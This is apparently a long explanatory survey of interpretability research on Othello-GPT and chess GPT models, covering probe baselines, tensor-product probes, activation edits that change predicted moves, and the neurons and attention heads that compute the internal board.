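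| Information available | Black, white, empty | Mine, yours, empty |
|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer) | 46% | 46% |
| Location and move number | 62% | 62% |
| Also recent moves | 66% | 66% |
| Also who played on each square, and when | 80% | 81% |
| Othello-GPT's activations, linear probe | 74.5% | 98.6% |
| Othello-GPT's activations, nonlinear probe | 89.2% | 98.5% |

A classifier that never computes a flip can therefore label four in five squares correctly. Most of this accuracy comes from empty squares, which the third description identifies exactly. On occupied squares, the classifier labels only 64% correctly as black or white. The best single prediction for a disc is often that it still has its original colour, but this is wrong for many discs.

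The linear probe with relative labels recovers 92% of the headroom above the floor. This is better evidence than its raw accuracy of 98.6%, because it concerns the part of the board that depends on flips. The linear probe with black and white labels scores 74.5%, which is below the floor ($U_H = -0.30$), so its score is no evidence that the network has computed any flips. This doesn't mean that the network lacks the information, since the relative probe reads the board from the same network.

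A second calculation, using only linear classifiers, gives the same answer. It addresses the objection that the comparison may be unfair because Garg's floor comes from a more flexible kind of classifier than a linear probe. Garg trained one linear classifier on the description without flips and another on the description together with the activations. Adding the activations raised accuracy from 80.8% to 98.9% for relative labels but didn't improve it for black and white labels, where it went from 76.8% to 76.7%.

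Garg's nonlinear probe recovered only 45% of the headroom with black and white labels, but this does not show that Li and colleagues' original evidence was weak. Garg's probes had only about 4,700 training positions per square, fewer than in the original study, and Garg treats their scores as lower bounds. Li and colleagues' two-layer probe was right 98.3% of the time, which would be about 91% of the headroom measured against the same floor of 80%, although the test games were different. Garg's results do show that the relative encoding is easier to learn to read, because with the same few examples, a linear probe with relative labels got almost everything right and a nonlinear probe with black and white labels did not.

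The untrained network's accuracy of about 74% is well below the floor, so no flips are needed to explain it. The 90.9% that Nanda and colleagues found after the first layer is above the floor, which suggests that the network has begun to account for flips by then. No comparable floor is available for Chess-GPT, and the untrained chess network's 75% is a poor substitute. SAN names the piece and its destination, so a simple record of the latest piece to arrive on each square would probably score much higher than 75%, and the gap between 75% and 99.6% probably overstates how much real computation the chess probes can show.

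Garg applied the same method to probes of large language models, and some did much worse than the Othello probes. Probes that read a user's age, gender, education and social status from a chatbot's activations had a reported accuracy of 94% to 98%. A classifier that used only the wording of the conversations reached 92% to 98%, which leaves almost no room for a probe to do better.

The main limitation is that the result depends on what the floor includes. Garg's richest description contains no information about flips, but a better one could estimate them with rough rules, such as counting how many opposing discs have since been placed nearby. Garg acknowledges that this would raise the floor and lower every $U_H$. The 92% therefore shows that the activations contain the effects of flips, but not whether the network finds them with a general procedure or with many approximate rules.

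### What the probes for different squares have in common

Sixty-four separate probes treat the board as 192 unrelated facts, such as "F5 is mine" or "D4 is empty". The researcher arranges these facts into a grid by deciding which probe belongs to which square. The network could have 192 unrelated directions and nothing that resembles a board. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested whether the directions are related.

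They designed a probe that has to build every fact from shared parts. It learns one vector $\mathbf{r}_s$ for each square $s$ and one vector $\mathbf{f}_c$ for each content $c$ (mine, yours or empty). A third part, $M$, turns the network's activations $x$ into a table of numbers, the binding matrix $B = M(x)$, which records what is on which square. The score for content $c$ on square $s$ is

$$\ell_{s,c} = \mathbf{r}_s^{\top} B\, \mathbf{f}_c.$$

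The vectors for squares and contents are the same for every position, and only $B$ changes during the game. An ordinary linear probe can learn separate directions for "F5 is mine" and "F5 is yours". Here, both must use the same vector for F5, and "F5 is mine" must use the same vector for "mine" as all the other squares.

Despite this restriction, the probe reached 99% accuracy with square vectors of 52 numbers and content vectors of two numbers. At that size it has 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for the 64 linear probes. It could not reach that accuracy with one-number content vectors. When Lee and colleagues plotted the two-number content vectors, the main axis separated empty squares from occupied ones, and the other axis separated "mine" from "yours".

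A smaller probe could succeed simply because the 192 directions are highly redundant in some other way. To check this, Lee and colleagues compressed the linear probes with truncated singular value decomposition, a standard method that keeps the most important patterns in a table of numbers without assuming anything about squares or contents. The compressed version was only 85% accurate at the same size as their probe, and it needed about one and a half times as many weights to reach 99%. Splitting the facts into squares and contents therefore fits the network's activations better than compression alone does.

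The size of the square vectors matters for this argument. With 64 numbers for each of the 64 squares, the probe has enough room to store every linear probe separately, and Lee and colleagues found that it does little more than rewrite them in another form. With fewer than 64 numbers per square, the linear probes have to share space, but directions calculated from the smaller probe were still very similar to those of linear probes trained independently.

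In their last test, Lee and colleagues checked whether the square vectors reflected the shape of the board. Neither the probe nor Othello-GPT received information about which squares are next to each other. Yet about 60% of the nearest neighbours among the vectors were also neighbours on the board, and most of the rest lay on the same row, column or diagonal.

Some of this pattern could come from the positions themselves, because neighbouring squares tend to have related contents. Lee and colleagues therefore trained two comparison probes. One used real Othello positions but replaced Othello-GPT's activations with an artificial code, which assigned a random vector to each combination of square and content and summed the vectors for each position. The other used boards with randomly chosen contents. They measured how much of the variation in similarity between square vectors depended on how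 many rows and columns apart the squares are. The share was 54% for Othello-GPT, 24% for the artificial code and 3% for the random boards. So the statistics of real positions account for part of the geometry, but Othello-GPT's activations add a good deal more. Li and colleagues had seen hints of this in plots of their own probes' weights. The plots for trained networks looked more like a grid than those for an untrained network, although even the untrained one gave a jumbled version of the board.

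These results make it harder to describe Othello-GPT's board as a collection of unrelated facts connected only by a researcher's labels, but they don't show that the network has separate parts for squares and their contents. Lee and colleagues explicitly avoid claiming that the network computes with tensor products, the mathematical operation behind their probe, and they did not study how the structure relates to the way the network computes its predictions. Cao and colleagues have since read the board with probes of the same design, and have also used linear probes to tell legal moves from illegal ones. The method also requires a researcher to know in advance what structure to look for. Squares and discs are obvious candidates in Othello, but the parts are much less clear for a network trained on ordinary text.

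## Changing the internal board and watching the predicted moves

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a simple example of information that a probe can read but the network doesn't use. Suppose a network's activations have two parts, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, and the later layers use only $Z_2$. If $Z_1$ contains the board, a probe can read the board perfectly, but $Z_1$ has no influence on the predicted move. This is a realistic worry when activations have hundreds of dimensions, because some linear probe will probably pick out a simple fact that the network never uses.

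To test whether the network uses its internal board, a researcher keeps the transcript the same, changes the activations so that the probe decodes a different board, and lets the network finish its prediction. In the example above, changing $Z_1$ would not affect the prediction. If the network uses the board, it should start to predict moves that are legal on the new board, including some that are illegal on the real one.

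### Editing one square of Othello-GPT's board

Li and colleagues ran this test on Othello-GPT with their two-layer probes. Each test case consists of a partial game, one square, and new content for that square, such as black instead of white. They run the network as far as a chosen layer and take the residual stream $x$ at the latest move. The probe's weights now stay fixed, and the activations change instead:

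$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{CE}(p_\theta(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

In this formula, $p_\theta$ is the probe, $B'$ is the edited board and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The loss $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is large when the probe gives the new content a low probability. Its gradient points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so a small step the other way raises that probability. After enough steps, the probe predicts the new content, and the network computes its next layer from the edited activations.

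One edit is usually not enough, because it changes only the stream at the latest move. Attention heads in the next layer can still read the streams of earlier moves, which contain information about the real board. In one case, Li and colleagues flipped the disc on C4 after the fifth layer, but the probe decoded its old colour again after the sixth. They therefore repeated the edit after every remaining layer, and the old colour did not return.

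Li and colleagues got the best results by starting at layer 4 and editing five layers in all. The earliest layers do not yet represent the board reliably. If the edits start very late, the probe's output matches the new board, but too few layers remain to compute which moves are legal on it.

The same 512 numbers encode all 64 squares, so an edit to one square may also change others. Li and colleagues added a term to the loss to penalize such changes, but it did not clearly help. The network made 0.22 errors per case without the penalty and between 0.19 and 0.77 with it, depending on the penalty's weight.

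### Counting the errors

The opening F5 F6 illustrates how Li and colleagues score an edit. Black has discs on D5, E4 and F5, White has discs on D4, E5 and F6, and it is Black's turn. The legal moves are C4, D3, E6 and F7. If an edit changes E5 from white to black, Black can no longer play E6, because that move flanked the white disc on E5. But the new black disc makes C3 legal, since it now flanks D4, and G7 legal, since it now flanks F6. The legal moves on the edited board are therefore C3, C4, D3, F7 and G7.

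Li and colleagues take the network's $N$ most probable moves, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on the edited board (here, 5). They then count the illegal moves on that list and the legal moves missing from it, and add the two counts.

| Five most probable moves | Illegal moves listed | Legal moves missing | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3, C4, D3, F7, G7 | none | none | 0 |
| C3, C4, D3, E6, F7 | E6 | G7 | 2 |
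| B2, C4, D3, E6, F7 | B2, E6 | C3, G7 | 4 |

The last row is the result expected if the edit had no effect: the four moves that are legal on the real board, plus an arbitrary fifth.

In 1,000 cases where the edited board could occur in a legal game, the network made an average of 0.12 errors after the edit, compared with 2.68 without it. The network's list and the list of legal moves both have $N$ entries, so each illegal move on the network's list leaves out a legal one, which makes two errors. An average of 0.12 therefore means that at most 6% of the cases contained any error.

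A second set of 1,000 cases used boards that no legal game can reach, such as the edited board in the example. Black's first move always leaves four black discs and one white disc, and White's reply adds a white disc and flips at least one black one. White must then have at least three discs, but the edited board has only two. These cases averaged 0.06 errors after the edit and 2.59 without it.

The unreachable boards rule out one explanation of the first result, that the network learned which moves go with which familiar positions and the edit simply switched it from one familiar position to another. The network cannot have learned moves for a position that never occurs. Li and colleagues describe these boards as far from anything in the training data, which fits the whole position better than its parts. Only one square differs from an ordinary board, and the lines of discs that make a move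 legal may all be common. Like the test with the missing opening, this test is good evidence against memorisation, but not against the network using many local rules.

### Adding a single vector

Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with one addition at each layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_{\text{new}},$$

where $d_{\text{new}}$ is the linear probe's direction for the new content, such as "E5 is mine". The two methods are closely related. For a linear probe that gives content $c$ the probability $p_c$, one of Li and colleagues' gradient steps works out as

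$$x' = x + \alpha\Big(d_{\text{new}} - \sum_c p_c\, d_c\Big).$$

This intervention adds the direction for the new content and subtracts an average of all three directions, weighted by the probe's current output. Nanda and colleagues only add the direction for the new content.

The simpler method worked at least as well as the gradient method. The network averaged 0.10 errors per case after the simpler method flipped discs, compared with 0.12 after the gradient method did. For erasing discs, the figures were 0.02 and 0.11. Without any edit, there were about 2.7 errors per case in both tests. Erasing a disc is a demanding test because the transcript still lists a move to that square.

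Nanda and colleagues also trained a probe to read which discs the latest move had flipped. They subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of those discs, without editing its owner. Errors fell from 1.686 to 0.486 per case, so the network seems to use this information too, although the edit was less reliable than changing the owner directly.

Like Li and colleagues, they found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. One possible reason is that later layers still use information that earlier layers added to the residual stream before the edit. Another is self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a disturbance. Either could explain the reversal on C4. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg similarly suggest that several layers may read the board from the residual stream and write to it, so changing it in one place leaves other uses of it untouched.

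### Which layers use the board

A strong enough edit can work at a single layer. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) trained a copy of Othello-GPT on five million random games and flipped two discs at once with one edit at layer 4. The model's predicted moves then matched the edited board almost perfectly.

Baldwin then replaced the entire residual stream at the latest move. For any chosen board, inverting the linear probe gives 512 numbers that make the probe report that board. Baldwin inserted the numbers for a board from a different game, which deletes everything at that move that the probe does not read. The network still clearly separated legal from illegal moves on the inserted board, although its probabilities were not perfect. In roughly 28,000 tests, the replacement worked best after layers 4 and 5, even though the probe was most accurate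 at layer 6. When Baldwin made the replacement too early, the internal board mostly reverted to the one in the transcript.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found a similar pattern with a different test. They took two possible next moves in the same game, ran the network on the second, and edited its activations to match the board after the first. If the edit works, the network's scores for the following move should resemble those it gives after the first move. Over 50 games, the edit worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. It had no apparent effect in the last two layers, where their probe was still 99.5% accurate. The board evidently stays readable after the network has finished using it, which may help explain why Balogh and Jelasity reported a contrary result about final-layer probes in chess models.

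Hazineh and colleagues also trained networks with a single layer. The smallest, with one attention head, made legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read much of the board from one-layer networks. Editing that board did not steer their moves. The board information therefore seems readable but unused, which the design almost guarantees. Only the final step, which converts the vector into probabilities, follows the single layer, and that step cannot compute whether a line of discs makes a move legal. A four-layer network with one head per layer responded to edits much as the full model does.

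Baldwin also edited the network's representation of whose turn it is. A linear probe reads the turn with over 99% accuracy, and the directions for "Black to play" and "White to play" are almost exact opposites. After an edit at layer 1, the probed board did not change immediately, but over the next few layers the network reassigned most of the discs to the other player, as expected from the relative encoding. This suggests that the network uses the turn to compute who owns each disc. The new board had some errors, and in Baldwin's example the network gave two illegal moves as much probability as the legal ones.

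### Latent saliency maps

Li and colleagues also used edits to explain individual predictions. They choose one predicted move and record its probability, $p_0$. They then edit each square $s$ in turn, record the new probability $p_s$, and calculate

$$S_s = p_0 - p_s.$$

A large positive value means the prediction depended on the content of that square. Li and colleagues call a board coloured by these values a latent saliency map. It shows which squares mattered to the prediction, whereas an ordinary saliency map would show which moves in the transcript mattered.

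For the network trained on synthetic games, the high values fall almost entirely on the squares that make the move legal. The maps for the championship network also show high values on many other squares. That makes sense, because strong players' moves depend on the rest of the position too. Hazineh and colleagues drew similar maps for illegal moves and found that a move's score went up when they edited a disc in a way that would make the move legal.

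The maps can miss squares that matter because each edit changes only one square. In the game F5 F6 E6 F4, White's last move flips E4 along one line and F5 along another. If an edit makes either disc white, F4 is still legal because it flips the other, so neither disc would get a high value. When a move flips two discs in the same line, only the one nearer the new disc shows up on the map, because the move remains legal if the farther one changes colour.

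### Removing chess pieces

Karvonen tested whether Chess-GPT uses its internal board by removing pieces from that board in 5,000 positions. The unedited network first predicts a move, such as moving a pawn from c2 to c3. Karvonen then subtracts the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the residual stream at several layers, leaves the transcript unchanged, and samples five new moves. If the network uses its internal board, these moves should be legal on a board without the pawn.

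| Network | Edit | Legal on the real board | Legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | No | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers | Yes | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers | No | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers | Yes | 81.8% | 90.4% |

The rise from about 41% to 92% does not prove that the edited network treats the missing piece's square as empty. Most of the unedited network's failures come from moving that piece, so an edit could raise the score just by discouraging moves with it.

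The figures for the real board are better evidence. After the edit, 14.6% of the 16-layer network's moves were illegal on the real board, but only 8.0% were illegal on the edited one. So at least 6.6% of its moves were legal only because the piece was gone. Karvonen gives the example of a queen moving from d3 to c2, where the pawn had been.

The edits also had side effects. After Karvonen removed the c2 pawn, the probes no longer detected it, but the other pawns also became less distinct. The right strength for an edit varied from move to move. When Karvonen tried a range of strengths for each move, at least one gave a legal move in about 98% of cases. That is an upper limit on the method's success rate, because Karvonen used the correct answer to choose each strength.

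The effect of editing a single layer depended on its depth in the same way as in Othello. In the 8-layer network, the predicted moves were legal 7.7% of the time after an edit at the first layer, 85.5% after one at the fifth, and 42.5% after one at the last. The result at the last layer is hardly better than with no edit.

### A larger test with random controls

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, compared several kinds of edit in a different chess network. It has 12 layers and reads UCI notation, and its training data came from 94 million Lichess games played in June 2023. Instead of sampling moves, they added up the probability that the network gives to every legal continuation:

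$$P(y \mid B) = \sum_{v \in G_B} y_v,$$

where $y_v$ is the probability of token $v$ and $G_B$ is the set of tokens that continue a legal move on board $B$. Unedited, the network put 99.7% of its probability on legal continuations.

Each test removed the piece on the square that the network rated most probable. With the activations unchanged, 41.0% of predicted moves were legal on the board without that piece. Subtracting the linear probe's direction for the piece from the activations raised this to 88.8%. The results for this and two other edits cover 498,058 interventions.

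Adding a random vector of the same length left the network's top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, whereas adding the probe's vector left it unchanged only 0.05% of the time. The effect must therefore depend on the vector's direction, not just its length. Davis and colleagues also tried adding the network's own activations from six tokens later in the game. Only 55.0% of the probability then went to moves that were legal on the current board, and 62.0% to moves that were legal on the later one. They think this vector carries too much other information. It also adds the later position without removing the current one, so a muddled prediction isn't surprising.

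Edits based on sparse autoencoders barely improved on the 41.0% baseline, although the researchers had hoped they would be cleaner. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, each intended to represent a single concept. Probes trained on these lists recovered the board state with 88% accuracy, compared with 95% for ordinary linear probes.

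The 88.8% has the same weakness as Karvonen's 92%, because an edit could raise the score just by making the network less likely to move the removed piece. One example from the same paper avoids this problem. After e2e4 d7d5, the network gave 75.8% of its probability to White's e4 pawn capturing the pawn on d5. Davis and colleagues edited only Black's pawns, moving the one on d5 back to d7 and the one on e7 forward to e5. White's e4 pawn then had nothing to capture and no free square ahead of it. The network gave that pawn's moves almost no probability and put 76% on moving the d2 pawn. Since the edit did not target the e4 pawn, the network must have used the surrounding squares.

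### Changing the estimate of skill

Karvonen used the same technique on Chess-GPT's estimate of how strong the players are. The skill vector is the average activation over 2,000 games between strong players minus the average over 2,000 games between weak players. Adding the vector at every character of the transcript should make the network continue the game as stronger players would, and subtracting it should do the opposite.

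| Network and opening | No edit | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

These are win rates over 5,000 games, again against the weakest level of Stockfish. The vector helped most after random openings, where it raised the larger network's win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. That recovers about half the gap between random and normal openings. This result supports Karvonen's suggestion that the network plays badly after a random opening partly because it imitates weak players. In normal games, the vector made little difference. Karvonen points out that the average rating in the training games was already above the network's level, leaving little room for improvement.

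The large drops when Karvonen subtracted the vector are weaker evidence, because damaging a network is easier than improving it. But the edits were mild enough that over 98% of moves remained legal.

### What a successful edit leaves uncertain

An edit can produce activations that never occur in an ordinary game. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's normal activations have two coordinates and fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both normal, but combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, at a distance of $r\sqrt{2}$ from the origin. In practice, they found unusual activations with all three common editing methods they examined.

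This is often harmless. If $h$ is a normal activation and the next layer's weights $W$ ignore the unusual part $v$, then $W(h+v) = Wh$. But the unusual part might activate a pathway that is silent in ordinary games and happens to produce the expected answer. The edit would then seem to confirm a mechanism that the network does not normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network, nobody knows in advance which edits succeed for the right reason.

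Grant and colleagues did not test Othello-GPT, but the objection applies to it, especially when researchers edit many layers at once. Chawla and colleagues add vectors at all eight layers of their own Othello networks and acknowledge that this may be more than necessary. Still, a hidden pathway would have to turn the new contents of a square into the correct set of legal moves in at least 94% of Li and colleagues' cases, and it is hard to see why a pathway that plays no part in ordinary games would do that so well.

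An edit may also change something other than what the researcher intended. In one of Baldwin's tests, flipping the disc on A1 should have had no effect on the legal moves. But the probe's directions for A1 and B2 overlap, so the edit flipped B2 as well, and the network wrongly gave the legal move B4 a low probability. That low probability was consistent with the board the network now represented, with both discs flipped. Baldwin could not tell whether the network itself stores the two squares in overlapping directions or the probe had only learned that their contents are correlated.

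Edits can fail more completely when the edited feature is correlated with the board. Baldwin trained another network on games in which the moves favoured one corner. A probe identified the favoured corner with 99% accuracy, but a probe on a network not trained on such games reached 93%, because the corner can be inferred from the discs. Editing the corner immediately disturbed the internal board, and Baldwin never fully reversed the network's preference. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that editing along the probe's direction will change only one fact.

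A successful edit does not show that the probe has found the network's exact encoding. Chawla and colleagues trained a single network on both ordinary Othello and a variant in which flanked discs disappear instead of changing colour. The probe directions for the two games had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67, where 1 would mean identical directions. Yet editing boards in one game with the other game's probes worked almost as well as using the matching probes.

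Finally, an edit can show that the internal board influences the predicted moves, but not that it is the only influence. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the network first has every square right with the layer at which it first has every legal move right. From about move 30, the moves are often right at an earlier layer than the board, so in those cases the network cannot be deriving them from a finished board. Simpler rules may be enough as the board fills up. Yet edits still worked in these late positions, reducing errors from 1.988 to 0.112 per case. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has more than one way of finding legal moves, or that it makes a rough early prediction and later refines it using the board.

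In ordinary games, these routes would normally lead to the same predictions. When an edit makes them disagree, the predictions may follow the board partly because the researcher has edited it strongly at several layers. Showing that the board is the only route would require showing that it completely determines the network's output, which Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call causal completeness. Baldwin comes closest by replacing the whole residual stream at the latest move, so that it contains only the board. But attention heads in later layers can still read the unedited streams of all the earlier moves.

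## How the network works out the board

The editing experiments show that Othello-GPT uses its internal board, but not how it works out that board from a list of moves. To study this, researchers take one fact that a probe reads, such as who owns the disc on C4, and trace it back to the parts of the network that produced it. Linear probes make this possible. Every part of the network adds to the residual stream, so a linear probe's score splits into separate contributions:

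$$d \cdot x = d \cdot x^0 + \sum_h d \cdot a_h + \sum_n d \cdot m_n,$$

where $d$ is the probe's direction, $x^0$ is the original vector for the move, and $a_h$ and $m_n$ are what head $h$ and neuron $n$ have added (leaving out constant terms). Each MLP has 2,048 neurons. A neuron fires when its input matches a certain pattern, and it then adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how strongly it fires. The studies number the eight layers from 0 to 7, so layer 0 is the first.

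### Marking the squares already played

To find the empty squares, the network only has to copy information about earlier moves to the current position. Nanda and colleagues showed that the heads in layer 0 do this. For each square, they calculated the vector that a head adds to later positions after a move there, and compared it with the probe's direction for "empty". The average cosine similarity was −0.86, where −1 means opposite directions, so the residual stream represents "empty" as roughly "not played". The probe distinguishes empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before these heads run and 98.9% afterward.

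*How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a note from a 2024 project by Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, describes the neurons and attention heads involved. For every square except the four in the centre, layer 0 has one neuron that fires only when a player has just moved there. Neuron 1442, for example, detects a move to B3. Attention heads handle earlier moves. One head copies the previous move, another the move before that, and others attend to all the earlier moves of one player. The first head's role was checked by hand in 20 other games and the second head's in several, but the other heads' roles were only conjectured.

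### Carrying the colours forward

Working out who owns a disc is harder, because ownership depends on flips. Nanda and colleagues found that some heads attend only to every second position, which normally means to one player's moves. This fits the relative encoding of discs as mine and yours. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) reports that most heads in the network work this way, and that their attention hardly changes from one game to another. They seem to select positions by distance, regardless of the moves made there. If so, they would mix up the two players after a pass, which may be another reason the internal board becomes less accurate late in the game.

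Maar proposed that these heads copy each disc's colour from earlier positions, where the network has already worked out part of the board. In one example, the probe at position 19 reads D3 as "yours" when layer 1 begins. The attention heads change this to "mine", the disc's colour before the latest move, apparently by copying the result of a flip three moves earlier. A neuron in the same layer's MLP then marks the disc as flipped by the latest move and turns it back to "yours".

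The heads give more weight to recent positions, and the signal is strongest at positions where a disc has just flipped. The copied colour is therefore roughly the one the disc had after its last flip. Because the heads draw on about ten earlier positions, they can also correct a mistake in one of them. This suggests how the network manages without a finished board from the previous move. Each layer has only unfinished versions of the earlier boards, but it can combine many of them.

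To test the idea, Maar replaced the input to the attention heads with a version that kept little more than the probe directions for "mine", "yours" and "flipped". Over 64,000 games, the simplified heads gave the same colour as the real ones for 81.8% of occupied squares, and for 76.8% when Maar kept only "flipped". Both figures are well above chance for a choice between two colours, but Maar calls the mechanism a rough approximation.

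Nanda and colleagues' probe for discs flipped by the latest move has an F1 score of 0.75 after layer 0 and 0.97 after layer 5. Explaining how the MLPs determine which discs have flipped is harder than detecting the flips.

### A rule for one line of discs

Lin and colleagues argued that the network uses a bag of heuristics, meaning many separate rules that together give the right answer. Each rule covers a small part of the board and is often, but not always, right. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, another note from the project, traces one of these rules, which neuron 421 in layer 1 carries out. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron fires and pushes the internal board towards "yours" on B4, C4 and D4.

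The rule works in the position after C4 C5 D6 E3 B4, with White to move. The symbol ● stands for a black disc and ○ for a white one.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | · | · | · | · | ○ |
| **4** | · | ● | ● | ○ | ○ |
| **5** | · | · | ● | ● | ○ |
| **6** | · | · | · | ● | · |

White plays A4, which flanks the black discs on B4 and C4, and both turn white. It is now Black's turn, so B4, C4 and D4 are all "yours", as the rule predicts. (The note letters the rows instead of the columns, so its line of squares runs down the board, but the rule is the same.)

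Neuron 421 depends only on the latest move and on which squares are occupied, and layer 0 supplies both. It does not depend on whether B4 and C4 were black, or whether a white disc stood at the far end of the line. The layer-0 neuron that detects a move to A4 excites neuron 421. Another layer-0 neuron inhibits neuron 421 if B4 is still empty, and attention heads turn off this inhibition when B4 appears earlier in the transcript.

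In the note's check of the rule in 50 games, neuron 421 fired after the move to A4 in 44. In 37 of those, B4 and C4 both belonged to the player who had just moved. In the other seven, at least one belonged to the opponent, so the neuron shifted the network's internal board toward the wrong state. The network still represented these squares correctly by layer 4 at the latest. In the six games where the neuron did not fire, B4 or C4 was empty.

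A single rule explains only a small part of how the network works out the board. In the game where the author found neuron 421, the neuron accounted for about 37% of the change in the reading of C4 between layers 0 and 1. The move to A4 accounted for about 60% of the neuron's activation, so the rule explains roughly 22% of the change. Two other neurons contributed another 30%, and they also push several squares in the same line towards "yours". The author conjectures that the network combines a very large number of such rules. The seven corrected errors are consistent with this, but one traced rule is weak evidence for how the network computes the whole board.

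### Testing many rules at once

Maar tested a version of the idea in which each rule describes one complete capture: a direction, the number of discs to flip and the disc at the far end. For each rule, Maar listed the neurons that were more active when it applied. At each move, Maar left unchanged only the neurons listed for the rules that applied and fixed all the others at their average activation. If the listed neurons compute the flips, the probe should still find the right ones. The probe did no better than with every neuron fixed at its average, except in later layers, where the lists were so long that many neurons were left unchanged.

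Maar had expected the test to succeed and describes the failure as mild evidence against the theory that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules. Maar also warns that the test covered only a very specific set of rules and that the code may contain a bug. Those rules require a complete capture, while neuron 421, Lin and colleagues' example, doesn't. If the network relies on many partial rules that correct one another, leaving on only the neurons for complete captures would remove much of the computation. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that a neat set of neurons flips captured pieces than against the idea that the network uses a bag of heuristics.

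Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for rules without specifying them in advance. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict how strongly the neuron fires. Each prediction depends on the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the position, such as whether C4 is "mine" or whether the latest move flipped D4. In layer 5, the trees reached an $R^2$ (the share of the variation in a neuron's activation that the tree predicts) above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or about 45%.

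These rule-like neurons are most common in layers 5 and 6, where they mainly detect legal moves. Lin and colleagues had found similar neurons in layers 4 to 6, each responding to patterns of discs that make a particular move legal. Together, those neurons covered about three quarters of the patterns. This is good evidence that the network uses local rules to get from the board to the legal moves. It is weaker evidence of how the network computes the board in the first place, because the trees take the contents of the squares as input. Singh and colleagues' success and Maar's failure are compatible because they mostly concern different steps.

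Singh and colleagues also tested whether the network needs these neurons. When they replaced the neurons' activations with the trees' predictions, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the neurons or fixed them at their average activation, its accuracy dropped sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6.

In a more precise test, the researchers chose two lines of three squares for each possible move, one diagonal and one along a row or column. Either line could make the move legal. They switched off the neurons whose trees responded to one of the lines, the target, and then measured the move's probability in positions that contained only the target line and in positions that contained only the other line, the control.

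| Effect on the move | Target, all squares | Control, all squares | Target, outer 48 squares | Control, outer 48 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability (percentage points) | 5.7 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Probability fell below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Probability fell below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The neurons clearly matter more for the lines that their trees describe, but how much more depends on the measure. The average fall in probability is only about twice as large, but on the outer squares a near-total loss is ten times as common. Even on those squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability about two thirds of the time. Singh and colleagues take this to mean that the network has other ways of predicting these moves. Some of them may not fit rules about single neurons.

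In the last layer (layer 7), by contrast, the probability of the matching move rose by 15% on average when Lin and colleagues switched off the pattern-detecting neurons. These neurons seem to lower the probability of legal moves, which is useful because the network should give every legal move the same probability.

### When the moves come before the board

From about move 30, the network often gets the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the board, and this becomes more common as the game goes on. To find the layer at which the moves were right, Nanda and colleagues applied the network's final step to the residual stream after each layer, skipping the remaining layers. They counted the board as right only when the probe had all 64 squares correct.

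Nanda and colleagues repeated the comparison with two looser standards, because an error in a distant corner need not affect any legal move. One required only 90% of the squares to be right, and the other only the squares that make each legal move possible. The moves still came first in many late positions, so errors on irrelevant squares cannot fully explain this order.

Near the end of a game, the network may be able to find the legal moves without working out the colours of many discs. Suppose five squares are empty and four of them are legal moves. Picking four at random would give the right list one time in five. If all five are legal, the answer is the list of empty squares, which the network has by layer 0. But the effect begins at move 30, when about 30 squares are still empty, so the network must be using more than emptiness by then. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it might combine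 emptiness with other simple facts, such as whether a square is on the border or is surrounded by the player's own discs.

The finding implies that the network has a second way to find the legal moves, at least for part of the game. It also makes the lower accuracy of the board probes in late positions harder to explain. The network may not fully compute the board because it has an easier way to find the moves, or it may have learned the easier way because computing the full board is difficult. Nanda and colleagues could not tell which. The network still uses its internal board late in the game, since edits to it still change the predicted moves.

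The shortcut seems more likely to rely on partial facts about the position than on a second copy of the board. Singh and colleagues removed the original probe's directions from the activations after layer 5 and trained a new linear probe on what was left. The new probe was 33% accurate, compared with 99.4% for the original. A second copy could still exist in a form that linear probes can't detect.

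Maar found that the last MLP can also do without most of the residual stream at the current position. When Maar gave it only the residual stream from after layer 0 and the output of the last layer's attention heads, the share of illegal top predictions rose only from 0.007% to 0.061%. Most of what the last MLP needs must therefore reach it through those heads. The heads read both the current position and earlier ones, so the experiment does not show which positions the information comes from.

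### Finding the board without labels

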